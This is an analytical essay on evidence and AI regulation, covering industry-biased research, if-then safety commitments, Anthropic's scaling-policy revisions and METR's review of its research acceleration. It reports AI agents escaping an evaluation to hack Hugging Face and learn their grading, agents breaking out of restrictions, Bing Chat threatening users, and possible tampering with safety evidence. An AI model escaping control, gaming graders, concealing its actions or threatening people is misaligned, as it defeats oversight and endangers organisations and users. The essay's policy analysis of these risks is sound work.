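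He answers the objection that AI researchers are too divided by arguing that climate scientists once were as well, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. By 2025 there was already broad agreement that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, even though experts disagreed about how large that risk was. Such agreement would have helped in 2024, but it would not have settled whether Newsom should sign the bill.

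### What 2026 changed

Several of the risks with only partial evidence in mid-2025 have since produced real incidents.

| Risk | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled hacking | AI agents broke into real companies' systems |
| Loss of control | Agents escaped restrictions and acted against other organisations, with no reported injuries |
| Biological attack | Attempts to misuse models, but no known AI-assisted attack with mass casualties |
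| Large effects on jobs | Disputed; US unemployment was still below 5 percent in May |
| Human extinction | Forecasts and theory only |

In the best-known incident, hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation in July got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded, according to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). The evidence on biology is weaker. Barrett cites a September report from Anthropic on criminals and state-backed groups that used its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. The report establishes that people try to do this, but not that the models helped them more than a textbook would have.

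Kapoor and Narayanan now write that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as hacking. They now want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their AI agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies govern themselves. They are not certain that AI will favor attackers over defenders, but they think there is enough evidence to justify urgent action.

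This is a notable shift on the second premise. In 2024, Kapoor co-wrote the finding that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. That finding depended on two explicit assumptions, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. The 2026 incidents involved closed models, so they don't refute the finding, but Kapoor now doubts the assumption about the balance. The two still prefer defences against specific risks to broad limits on AI development.

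They also maintain that the fourth premise has held up, because the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at concealing what they did, and the public reaction was fierce. *Why I'm Scared About AI* (jefftk, 2026) agrees that nobody was hurt but draws the opposite lesson, because OpenAI was not watching its agents closely enough to notice. The timeline in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) also suggests that the evidence was slow to arrive. By its account, agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May, the company said little until the end of July, and the public learned only in August how serious it had been.

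A delay of three months did little damage this time. That isn't enough to support the fourth premise, because more capable agents may be better at hiding what they do. In January 2026, Casado's firm was still arguing that governments should regulate how people use AI, not how companies develop it. These incidents came later, and the agents did the damage while their developers were still testing them, so a rule covering only customers' use would not have applied.

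## How the supply of evidence is biased

Some people want strong evidence before governments regulate AI, but much of that evidence comes from the companies that would face the rules. Casper and colleagues argue that this is one of several reasons the existing evidence is biased. A government that relies on it will keep neglecting the same kinds of risk, even if its officials read each study carefully.

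Biased evidence is a different problem from scarce evidence. Scarce evidence leaves an estimate uncertain, and the error could go either way. If the evidence is biased, collecting more of the same kind makes people more confident without making them more accurate.

### Risks that leave little evidence

In February 2023, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web. Users found that it sometimes became deceptive or aggressive, and it even threatened some of them. It could not carry out the threats, and Microsoft patched the problem, but the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues think that such a report would have helped other researchers a great deal, but that publishing it was not in Microsoft's public relations interest. The public knew about the threats because users had seen them, but a company that finds a fault before release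 can keep it secret.

Some effects are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily notice when a language model insults an ethnic group and train it to stop. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained this way still showed subtler prejudice in the words and ideas they associated with different groups. A regulator who counted only insults would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

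Harms that have never happened leave no record. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say that these successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. The successes were weak evidence of safety, because even if every launch had a 28 percent chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed about one time in 20. But Challenger is only partly a case of missing evidence. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had warned before the launch that cold weather could stop the seals from working, and managers gave more weight to the record of success.

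Researchers' backgrounds also affect what they look for. Most AI researchers are men, and most are white or Asian and speak English. Casper and colleagues note that Western debates about fairness often focus on race and gender, whereas India has 22 official languages and deep divisions of caste and religion. A bias test designed by American researchers may miss the prejudices that matter most in India. Casper and colleagues also cite a study of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which found that the papers emphasised performance far more than users' rights or ethics. According to *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), only 2 percent of those papers mentioned any way the technology might do harm.

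### Industry money

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. Companies also have ties to university researchers. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88 percent of AI faculty, and 97 percent of those working on ethics, had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them.

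*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry funded only 9 percent of papers at leading AI conferences in 2022, up from 0.6 percent in 1998, and that public and non-profit bodies were still the main supporters. This is compatible with the 88 percent figure, which counts people rather than papers. A professor who had one company grant in 2010 counts towards the 88 percent for the rest of her career, but her later papers count towards the 9 percent only if industry funded them.

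Industry can bias a field without fraud or pressure, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. A tie to a company therefore doesn't show that the company changed anyone's results. Suppose scientists honestly disagree about how to study a product, and the manufacturer funds only those whose methods tend to find little harm. Those scientists will publish more, win promotion and end up reviewing other people's papers. This happened in heart research, where drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to make anti-arrhythmic drugs look safe and effective.

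The choice of statistical standard can also introduce bias. Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold (p < 0.1) in a study of how its platform benefits well-being. A collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter standard. In that study, leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Trump by 2.6 percent, which would normally count as statistically significant (p = 0.015). After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made, the p-value rose to 0.076, and they treated the effect as not significant. The correction was good practice, but using a strict standard for possible harms and a lenient one for benefits makes researchers more likely to miss real harms.

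Companies can also influence which questions researchers study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from five leading developers and six American universities. Only 4 percent of the company papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise once people are using the models, such as misinformation or errors in medical settings. The university share was only 6 percent, so the commercial incentives that Strauss and colleagues largely blame can't be the whole explanation. University researchers also lack the companies' data on how people use the models.

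### Tobacco and oil

Casper and colleagues rely heavily on history when they warn against demands for more evidence. By the early 1950s, scientists had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1954, tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who safeguard public health. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) report in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that the industry then set up a research council, which by 1986 had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and the people in charge, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous.

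Much of this research was sound, which helped the strategy succeed because the companies could truthfully say that eminent scientists were still investigating. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* quotes one executive who wrote, "Doubt is our product." The companies' own research had confirmed the harm. The first regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs. In 1998, the largest companies agreed to a settlement estimated to cost them $200 billion or more over 25 years.

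Climate change involved more uncertainty, because most of the damage lay in the future. ExxonMobil's researchers still projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, according to the California report, but the company publicly called such projections speculative. In 1980, the American Petroleum Institute published an optimistic booklet about fossil fuels, six months after an engineer told its task force that warming could halt world economic growth.

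In both cases some of the uncertainty was real. Scientists in 1954 could not say exactly how smoke caused tumours, and the climate models of 1980 had wide margins of error. The companies treated doubt about the details as doubt about whether there was a serious danger.

Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and later turned against its campaign: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" goes too far, because a demand for proof can delay a product instead of its regulation, as when the Food and Drug Administration requires proof that a new drug is safe.

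### Whether AI companies are doing the same

The comparison applies only if an AI company privately knows of a danger, publicly denies it or plays it down, and uses the remaining doubt to delay a rule. Social media companies have come fairly close to doing this. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount how leaked documents revealed that Meta had studied Instagram's harmful effects on teenagers' mental health and kept the findings to itself.

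The evidence about AI models is weaker. Bing Chat's behaviour was public from the start. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind an outside assessment of its research in November 2026, but a company can have reasons for secrecy other than hiding a danger.

The California report says explicitly that it is not suggesting AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives. It notes that many have called for transparency and published thresholds at which they would take safety measures. Some AI leaders also warn about the dangers of their own products, which tobacco executives did not do. Hiscott mentions the cynical explanation that these leaders stress the risks to present themselves as the only people who can manage them, and so gain influence over their own regulation. This may be true of some of them, but if both denials and warnings count as signs of manipulation, nothing an executive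 says could be evidence against the explanation.

A bigger difference is that independent experts still disagree widely about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. By contrast, independent studies had linked smoking to cancer by the mid-1950s, and academic climate projections later agreed with Exxon's. So AI companies did not have to manufacture doubt about catastrophic risk, though they may benefit from that doubt.

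Casper and colleagues print three pleas for caution with the subject blacked out and invite readers to guess which is about AI. One came from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, one from an opponent of climate action in 1990, and one from members of Congress opposing SB 1047. The three are hard to tell apart, but an honest person facing real uncertainty would use much the same words. Suppose 10 percent of new products are seriously dangerous, and companies call for more evidence in 95 percent of the dangerous cases and 90 percent of the safe ones. Such a call would raise the chance that a product is dangerous only from 10 to 10.5 percent.

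The choice of examples is also one-sided. Casper and colleagues list tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and in all four cases, the people who wanted to wait were wrong. A fair test of the pattern would include scares that proved unfounded.

### Undisclosed affiliations

Casper and colleagues direct some of this suspicion at the 2024 article in which Bommasani and colleagues asked for a high standard of evidence. The article listed its seventeen authors only by university or research institute, but five also had positions in industry. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as World Labs, Together AI and Databricks. A note added in October 2024 said several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views, but it did not name the companies. Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden"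 and say a policymaker who knew about them might have read the article very differently.

They are right that people who want a high bar for regulation should tell readers if they have a stake in a company that might be regulated. But "conveniently" implies a motive, and they offer no evidence of one. The transparency rules that the article favoured would also have imposed duties on companies like its authors' own.

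In the 2025 version of the argument, at least eight of the 20 authors disclosed ties to companies, including part-time employment at Meta, consulting for the chipmaker Nvidia and the executive chairmanship of Databricks. The group still wanted AI companies to disclose more, so its members' interests were a poor guide to what they recommended.

Research on social media has the same problem on a larger scale. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. About 49 percent of the papers had a tie recent enough for the journal's disclosure rules to cover it, but only 20 percent disclosed one. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent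 had such a tie.

Some of these ties are weak, since a Google grant counts even if the paper is about X. The more worrying pattern is that industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This fits the suspicion that companies direct attention towards users and away from their products, but does not prove it, since researchers who study platform design may not want the companies' money.

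### What commenters give regulators

Industry may dominate the production of evidence without dominating what regulators receive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tested this. An American federal agency planning a rule usually opens a file, called a docket, and invites written comments from the public. The paper identified 40 dockets on AI at ten agencies, with 13,698 comments. Removing mass mailings and submissions too short to contain much substance left 2,664.

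A language model then picked out the citations in each comment, along with the sentences they supported. The researchers checked its output against 4,813 passages they had marked by hand. The model found about 90 percent of the sentences containing citations, and about 82 percent of the sentences it returned were correct. The researchers sorted the cited sources by type and compared groups of commenters, adjusting for the length of each comment. The table shows how many citations each group supplied for every citation from a business.

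| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |

*The difference from businesses is not statistically significant.

Tran and colleagues summarise their results as showing that universities, government bodies and civil society groups supply more research and more law than businesses do. The finding is clear for research, but for law, only civil society groups and trade associations clearly supplied more than businesses.

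These results count against one kind of regulatory capture, in which companies gain control by overwhelming officials with technical material, but they are compatible with other kinds. A company that kept its findings secret would also cite very little, and companies can influence officials through lobbying, the press and congressional hearings. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the comments affected any rule.

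The business group includes every kind of firm that commented, not just AI developers. Some firms may leave the legal arguments to their trade associations. Counting citations is also a crude way to measure evidence, because a company can describe its own test results without citing anything, and an advocacy group can cite ten papers that don't support its point. Tran and colleagues suggest that business calls for evidence-based policy may be a delaying tactic, given how little evidence businesses cite. Their data don't show this, because they did not record which firms had made such calls.

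### Interested sources on every side

In the same comments, 38 organisations made 55 percent of all self-citations. Thirteen were civil society groups and ten were businesses, so industry is not alone in relying on its own evidence.

Safety advocates and their funders can be selective too. A foundation that fears an AI catastrophe may fund researchers who share its fears, and this can shape a field as company grants do, without anyone altering a result. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AI threatens the economic interests of lawyers, media companies, universities and many others, who may also press regulators for rules that suit them. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Google questioned a watchdog's criticism because Google's competitor Oracle funded the watchdog, and they note the irony that Google had accepted their own argument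 about funding.

AI companies have far more money than most of their critics, and they alone hold much of the data. An advocacy group can exaggerate a published result, but only a company can withhold the results of its internal tests.

A source with a stake in the outcome can also be right. Exxon's climate projections were accurate, and drug companies pay for trials that doctors rightly use, even though industry-funded trials tend to report larger benefits. The tobacco industry promoted research that correctly linked asbestos to lung cancer, and rejecting that research because of who paid for it would have been a mistake. But the industry was using the finding to draw attention away from cigarettes, so checking that each study is accurate is not enough.

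### Which way to correct

Officials who accept that the evidence is biased still need to know in which direction and by how much. Casper and colleagues think it understates harm. Selective disclosure and industry funding probably have that effect. But benefits, like harms, can be hard to measure or unprecedented. Researchers who set out to catch models misbehaving may also be more likely to publish when they succeed, which would make models look more dangerous than they are.

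If a regulator knew that companies disclosed half of their serious incidents, it could double the published number to estimate the total. If the share disclosed might be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, ten published incidents could mean anywhere from 11 to 100 in total. The regulator should then be less certain of the total, but it has no grounds for assuming that it is 100. It does have a good reason to require companies to report incidents, which is one of the rules Casper and colleagues propose.

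### Pre-registration, disclosure and adversarial review

To pre-register a study, researchers publish a dated plan of what they will measure and how, before they collect the data. If everyone does this, readers can find out how many studies there were. Suppose a product has a 50 percent chance of being harmful, and a study misses a real harm 30 percent of the time and reports a false one 5 percent of the time. A company publishes three studies that found no harm. If it ran only those three, the chance that the product is harmful falls to 3 percent. If it ran ten and published only three that found no harm, the chance falls only to 38 percent. Readers could not tell from the three papers which had happened, even though the researchers conducted every study honestly.

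Pre-registration works less well when a company controls the data. Meta and its academic partners registered their plans for the 2020 election research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the journal's editors and reviewers did not know Meta had also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around that time. They compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone is measuring its pollution. A company can also look at its data privately and register a study only if it likes the results.

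Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a study, but authors often leave out their ties to industry. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared journal editors' CVs with public records and found that the records showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded the editors. Journals could share a database of such ties instead of relying on each author's memory. Abdalla and Abdalla consider disclosure inadequate and would rather end or severely restrict researchers' financial relationships with industry. In AI, such restrictions could hinder research, because outsiders often need a company's cooperation to study its most capable models.

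In adversarial review, people who expect to find fault with a study examine it, ideally with access to the raw data. The reviewers don't have to be neutral, since opponents have good reason to look for each other's mistakes. For example, a sceptical group can design further tests for a model that a company reports is safe, and the company's engineers can look for flaws in the set-up when an advocacy group reports alarming behaviour. This works best when both sides agree beforehand which results would count against them. It also depends on access, because critics who see only a published summary can challenge its reasoning but can't discover a test that the company ran and left out.

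## Commitments triggered by test results

Adversarial review works best when both sides agree beforehand which results would count against them. Similarly, in an if-then commitment, a company or government promises to take a specific action if a specific finding occurs. For example, a developer might promise to block dangerous biology questions on any model that helps novices in a laboratory trial.

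People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree now on a response that a test result would trigger. Suppose a rule would cost developers $50 million, but only once a model can help a novice make a dangerous virus. One legislator thinks there is a 60 percent chance of this within five years, and another thinks there is a 2 percent chance. The first expects the rule to cost $30 million over that period and the second expects it to cost $1 million, so the second has little to lose by voting for it. But this works only for disputes about timing. Someone who thinks the rule would be excessive even if such a model existed has no reason to agree. Both legislators also have to trust the test used to determine whether a model has this ability.

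### Three kinds of trigger

Tests often give unclear results, so the promise has to cover those too. Suppose a company's evidence suggests a 40 percent chance that its new model would give a novice serious help. If the company promised to act when tests show danger, defined as a probability of at least 90 percent, it can release the model as it is. If it promised to act unless tests show safety, defined as a probability below 5 percent, it has to add safeguards first. The two promises lead to different decisions only when the probability is between 5 and 90 percent, but estimates based on tests of AI models often fall in that range.

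A company can also promise to act on a forecast, before any model has the ability. This helps when safeguards take a long time to build. Suppose AI has made a company's research 1.5 times as fast as before, the figure is growing by 5 percent a month, and the company considers twice the original speed dangerous. At that rate, the figure will reach 2 in about six months. If the safeguards take eight months to build and the company waits until it measures a figure of 2, it will finish them when the figure is nearly 3. To be ready in time, it should have started two months ago. But the growth may stop at 1.7, in which case the company will have built safeguards it didn't need.

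A promise to act unless a system is shown to be safe requires a way to show that it is. Operators in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil do this with a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The argument breaks that broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

The broad claim might be that releasing an AI model won't make novices significantly more likely to build a biological weapon. While models are weak, a developer can support this claim with tests that the model fails even when testers try hard to draw out its abilities. Once a model passes those tests, the developer has to argue that its filters block dangerous answers, that attackers can't reliably get around the filters, and that thieves can't steal the weights and run the model without the filters. If each claim independently has a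 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 86 percent.

### Anthropic's thresholds from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has since used all three kinds of trigger. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which paired levels of ability with the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined.

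The first version relied on tests chosen in advance, with a safety margin. Anthropic would test again whenever a model's effective compute (its training compute, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and the tests were supposed to give a warning while models were still a factor of six below the dangerous level. If someone could measure that margin, a model could not go from harmless to dangerous between two tests.

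The revision history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because evaluation science was not mature enough to determine how large it should be. The company also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. This moved the policy towards acting unless the company can show safety, rather than acting when tests show danger.

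In May 2025, the new trigger led Anthropic to switch on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices with chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards included classifiers, which are filters that check what users ask and what the model writes. Anthropic had not shown that the risk was high, so a promise to act only on demonstrated danger would have let it release the model without the safeguards.

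In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that these people were more likely to trick the filters than to steal the weights. The reasoning is plausible, but the change shows that a company making a voluntary if-then commitment can revise the safeguards it promised as well as the test results that trigger them.

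### The zone of ambiguity

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and that the science of evaluation could not provide "dispositive answers" about whether a model had crossed one.

Anthropic gave biology as an example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company had supported also gave ambiguous results. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty about the risk weakened that case.

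The company had two further reasons: American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules, and the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. The announcement cites a RAND report that describes the security needed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

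| | Versions from 2023 to 2025 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| When a model crosses a threshold | The company must have the safeguards for that level | The company follows its own plan and recommends stricter measures for the whole industry |
| If the safeguards aren't ready | It pauses | It must delay only in some situations, which depend on competitors |
| Future safeguards | Mostly undefined levels | A public roadmap of non-binding goals, on which the company grades itself |
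| Public account of the risk | Reports on abilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps the idea of a safety case, but mainly as a recommendation to the industry. At each threshold, a developer "should make a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument. It also warns of a problem that ordinary safety cases don't have, which is that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind the argument, and a deceptive system could tamper with the evidence about itself.

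Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

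Inconclusive evidence constrains Anthropic less under version 3 than it did in 2025. In 2025, doubt about the company's own model led to stricter safeguards. Under version 3, the promise to delay does not apply when there is doubt about competitors, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to resolve that doubt. It knows much less about other companies' unreleased models than about its own, so this condition will be hard to meet. The company says, however, that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

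### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite. He defended the rewrite on the day it came out, speaking for himself and not the company. His main argument is that a company loses the ability to show that a risk is low long before it can convince anyone else that the risk is high. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after helping to pay for a trial, it still could not convince others that the risk was high.

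The original plan assumed a single line between safe and dangerous, which companies would cross early enough to avoid imposing serious risk but late enough for their warnings to persuade governments. Karnofsky now thinks that assumption was a mistake. He expects that if Anthropic paused when it could show neither safety nor danger, it would look alarmist and some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity.

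He also argues that severe consequences distort the test. Under the old policy, if a model was found to have crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down, potentially for years, because it saw no way to build the necessary security in time. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models had not crossed those thresholds. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure. This is his best argument, and it applies to any test that a company both runs and interprets. But it is at least as good a reason to have somebody else judge the results as it is to soften the consequences.

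Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well when it set ambitious goals that the company could reach. To make the classifiers work, Anthropic needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal got them to cooperate. He believes the prospect of embarrassment motivated them more than the threat of a pause did. If so, a public roadmap could work about as well, though he calls this an open question. The experience with the classifiers can't settle it, because Anthropic built them while the threat of a pause was still in the policy.

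### The critics' reply

One objection is that a promise means little if a company can drop it before it becomes hard to keep. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and that the revision took effort, since he spent a year pushing for it. But he also reports that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, which means Anthropic removed the duty to pause when it might soon have applied. One reader had expected the commitments to weaken and was sadder about Karnofsky's attitude to government regulation, which the reader saw as shirking responsibility.

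Criticism grew as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the statement accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026).

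They ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably did not all want Anthropic to pause, but they could agree that its conduct did not match its warnings. That charge can be fair even if Karnofsky is right that a pause by one company would achieve little. He accepts that a pause might someday be the best way to raise the alarm, but he doesn't think he can describe the right circumstances precisely enough to promise one. This is a reasonable worry about a promise written years ahead. But without a promise, outsiders can't point to any finding that would oblige the company to stop regardless of what its competitors do.

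### The threshold for AI research

One of the thresholds in version 3 concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. In February 2026, Anthropic defined it as a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The company changed the definition in April and again in July, and said it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

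Under the July version, a company would cross the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also cross the threshold if there were a "dramatic acceleration" in its progress. For an acceleration to count, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the earlier rate, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

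Doubling the rate of progress is harder than it sounds. Suppose effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, because developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. To double that rate, a company would have to achieve two years of growth, a factor of 81, in one year. Doubling the researchers' productivity might not be enough, since progress also depends on other inputs such as computing power.

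The word "expect" means this threshold depends on a forecast. Anthropic can cross it before measuring a doubling, which gives the company more time to prepare. But Anthropic can also avoid crossing it by making a lower forecast.

### What METR found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risk of a catastrophe from automated research more than once. METR (2026) agreed with the February risk report that this risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

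In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it did not show how close the company was to its own threshold.

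METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold that serves as an early warning.

METR published its own estimate on the same day, 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

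| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| Growth in Anthropic's combined benchmark score | 1.9 times (95 percent interval, 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same score under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

All the ranges in the table include 2, so the published measurements can't settle whether Anthropic had observed a doubling. AI research therefore has a zone of ambiguity too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The scores also come from tasks with clear answers, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the results may not apply to messier work.

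METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. In one simple model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for experiments. If compute stays fixed, AI has to multiply the researchers' effective labour by about 3.5 to double progress. If compute also doubles, doubling the labour is enough. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became faster would buy them more computing power, so some of the acceleration should be credited to the extra computing power. The dispute matters for deciding what to regulate, but it may not affect whether the threshold is met, since 40 percent might also count as "substantially".

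### Evidence the public cannot see

Readers can't check METR's conclusion. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of how quickly the company's methods were improving and details of possible bottlenecks.

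METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say that they depended on redacted evidence, so Anthropic could not present a censored report as complete. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert with the same data might have reached a different estimate. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

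Anthropic's reason for secrecy is probably genuine. A detailed account of how AI speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, which would increase the danger the threshold is meant to warn about. But the case for hiding evidence then grows stronger as the evidence gets more alarming. For this threshold, public evidence will probably never be enough, and someone trustworthy has to see the unpublished evidence.

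### Meeting the threshold on expectations

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It did so in an amended S-1, which American companies file before selling shares to the public. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

A company that acts on expectations doesn't have to wait for a measurement that may stay ambiguous for months. But outsiders can't easily tell why Anthropic expected a doubling in November and had not declared one in August. Its progress may have changed, or METR's report may have made the earlier position hard to maintain. Investors can at least sue over misleading statements in the S-1 filing.

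The consequences in November were milder than they would have been under the old policy, largely because Anthropic had rewritten it in February. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers models past this threshold. It must delay only if one of the conditions about competitors applies. Karnofsky says that crossing the comparable threshold in the 2025 policy would have meant a pause or slowdown.

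### OpenAI's framework

Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, "High" and "Critical", for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too.

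OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is much harder to reach than Anthropic's threshold. A company would need either an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists or the ability to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Doubling the pace of progress would not meet the speed condition. Because that condition requires observed progress, a company might work five times as fast for months before the trigger applied. Two companies with the same evidence could therefore both keep their commitments, while only one declared that it had crossed a threshold.

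The two policies are closer on other points. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it would help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had used much the same reasoning two months earlier. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and ten months later Anthropic also made its promises depend on competitors.

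### Which trigger suits which uncertainty

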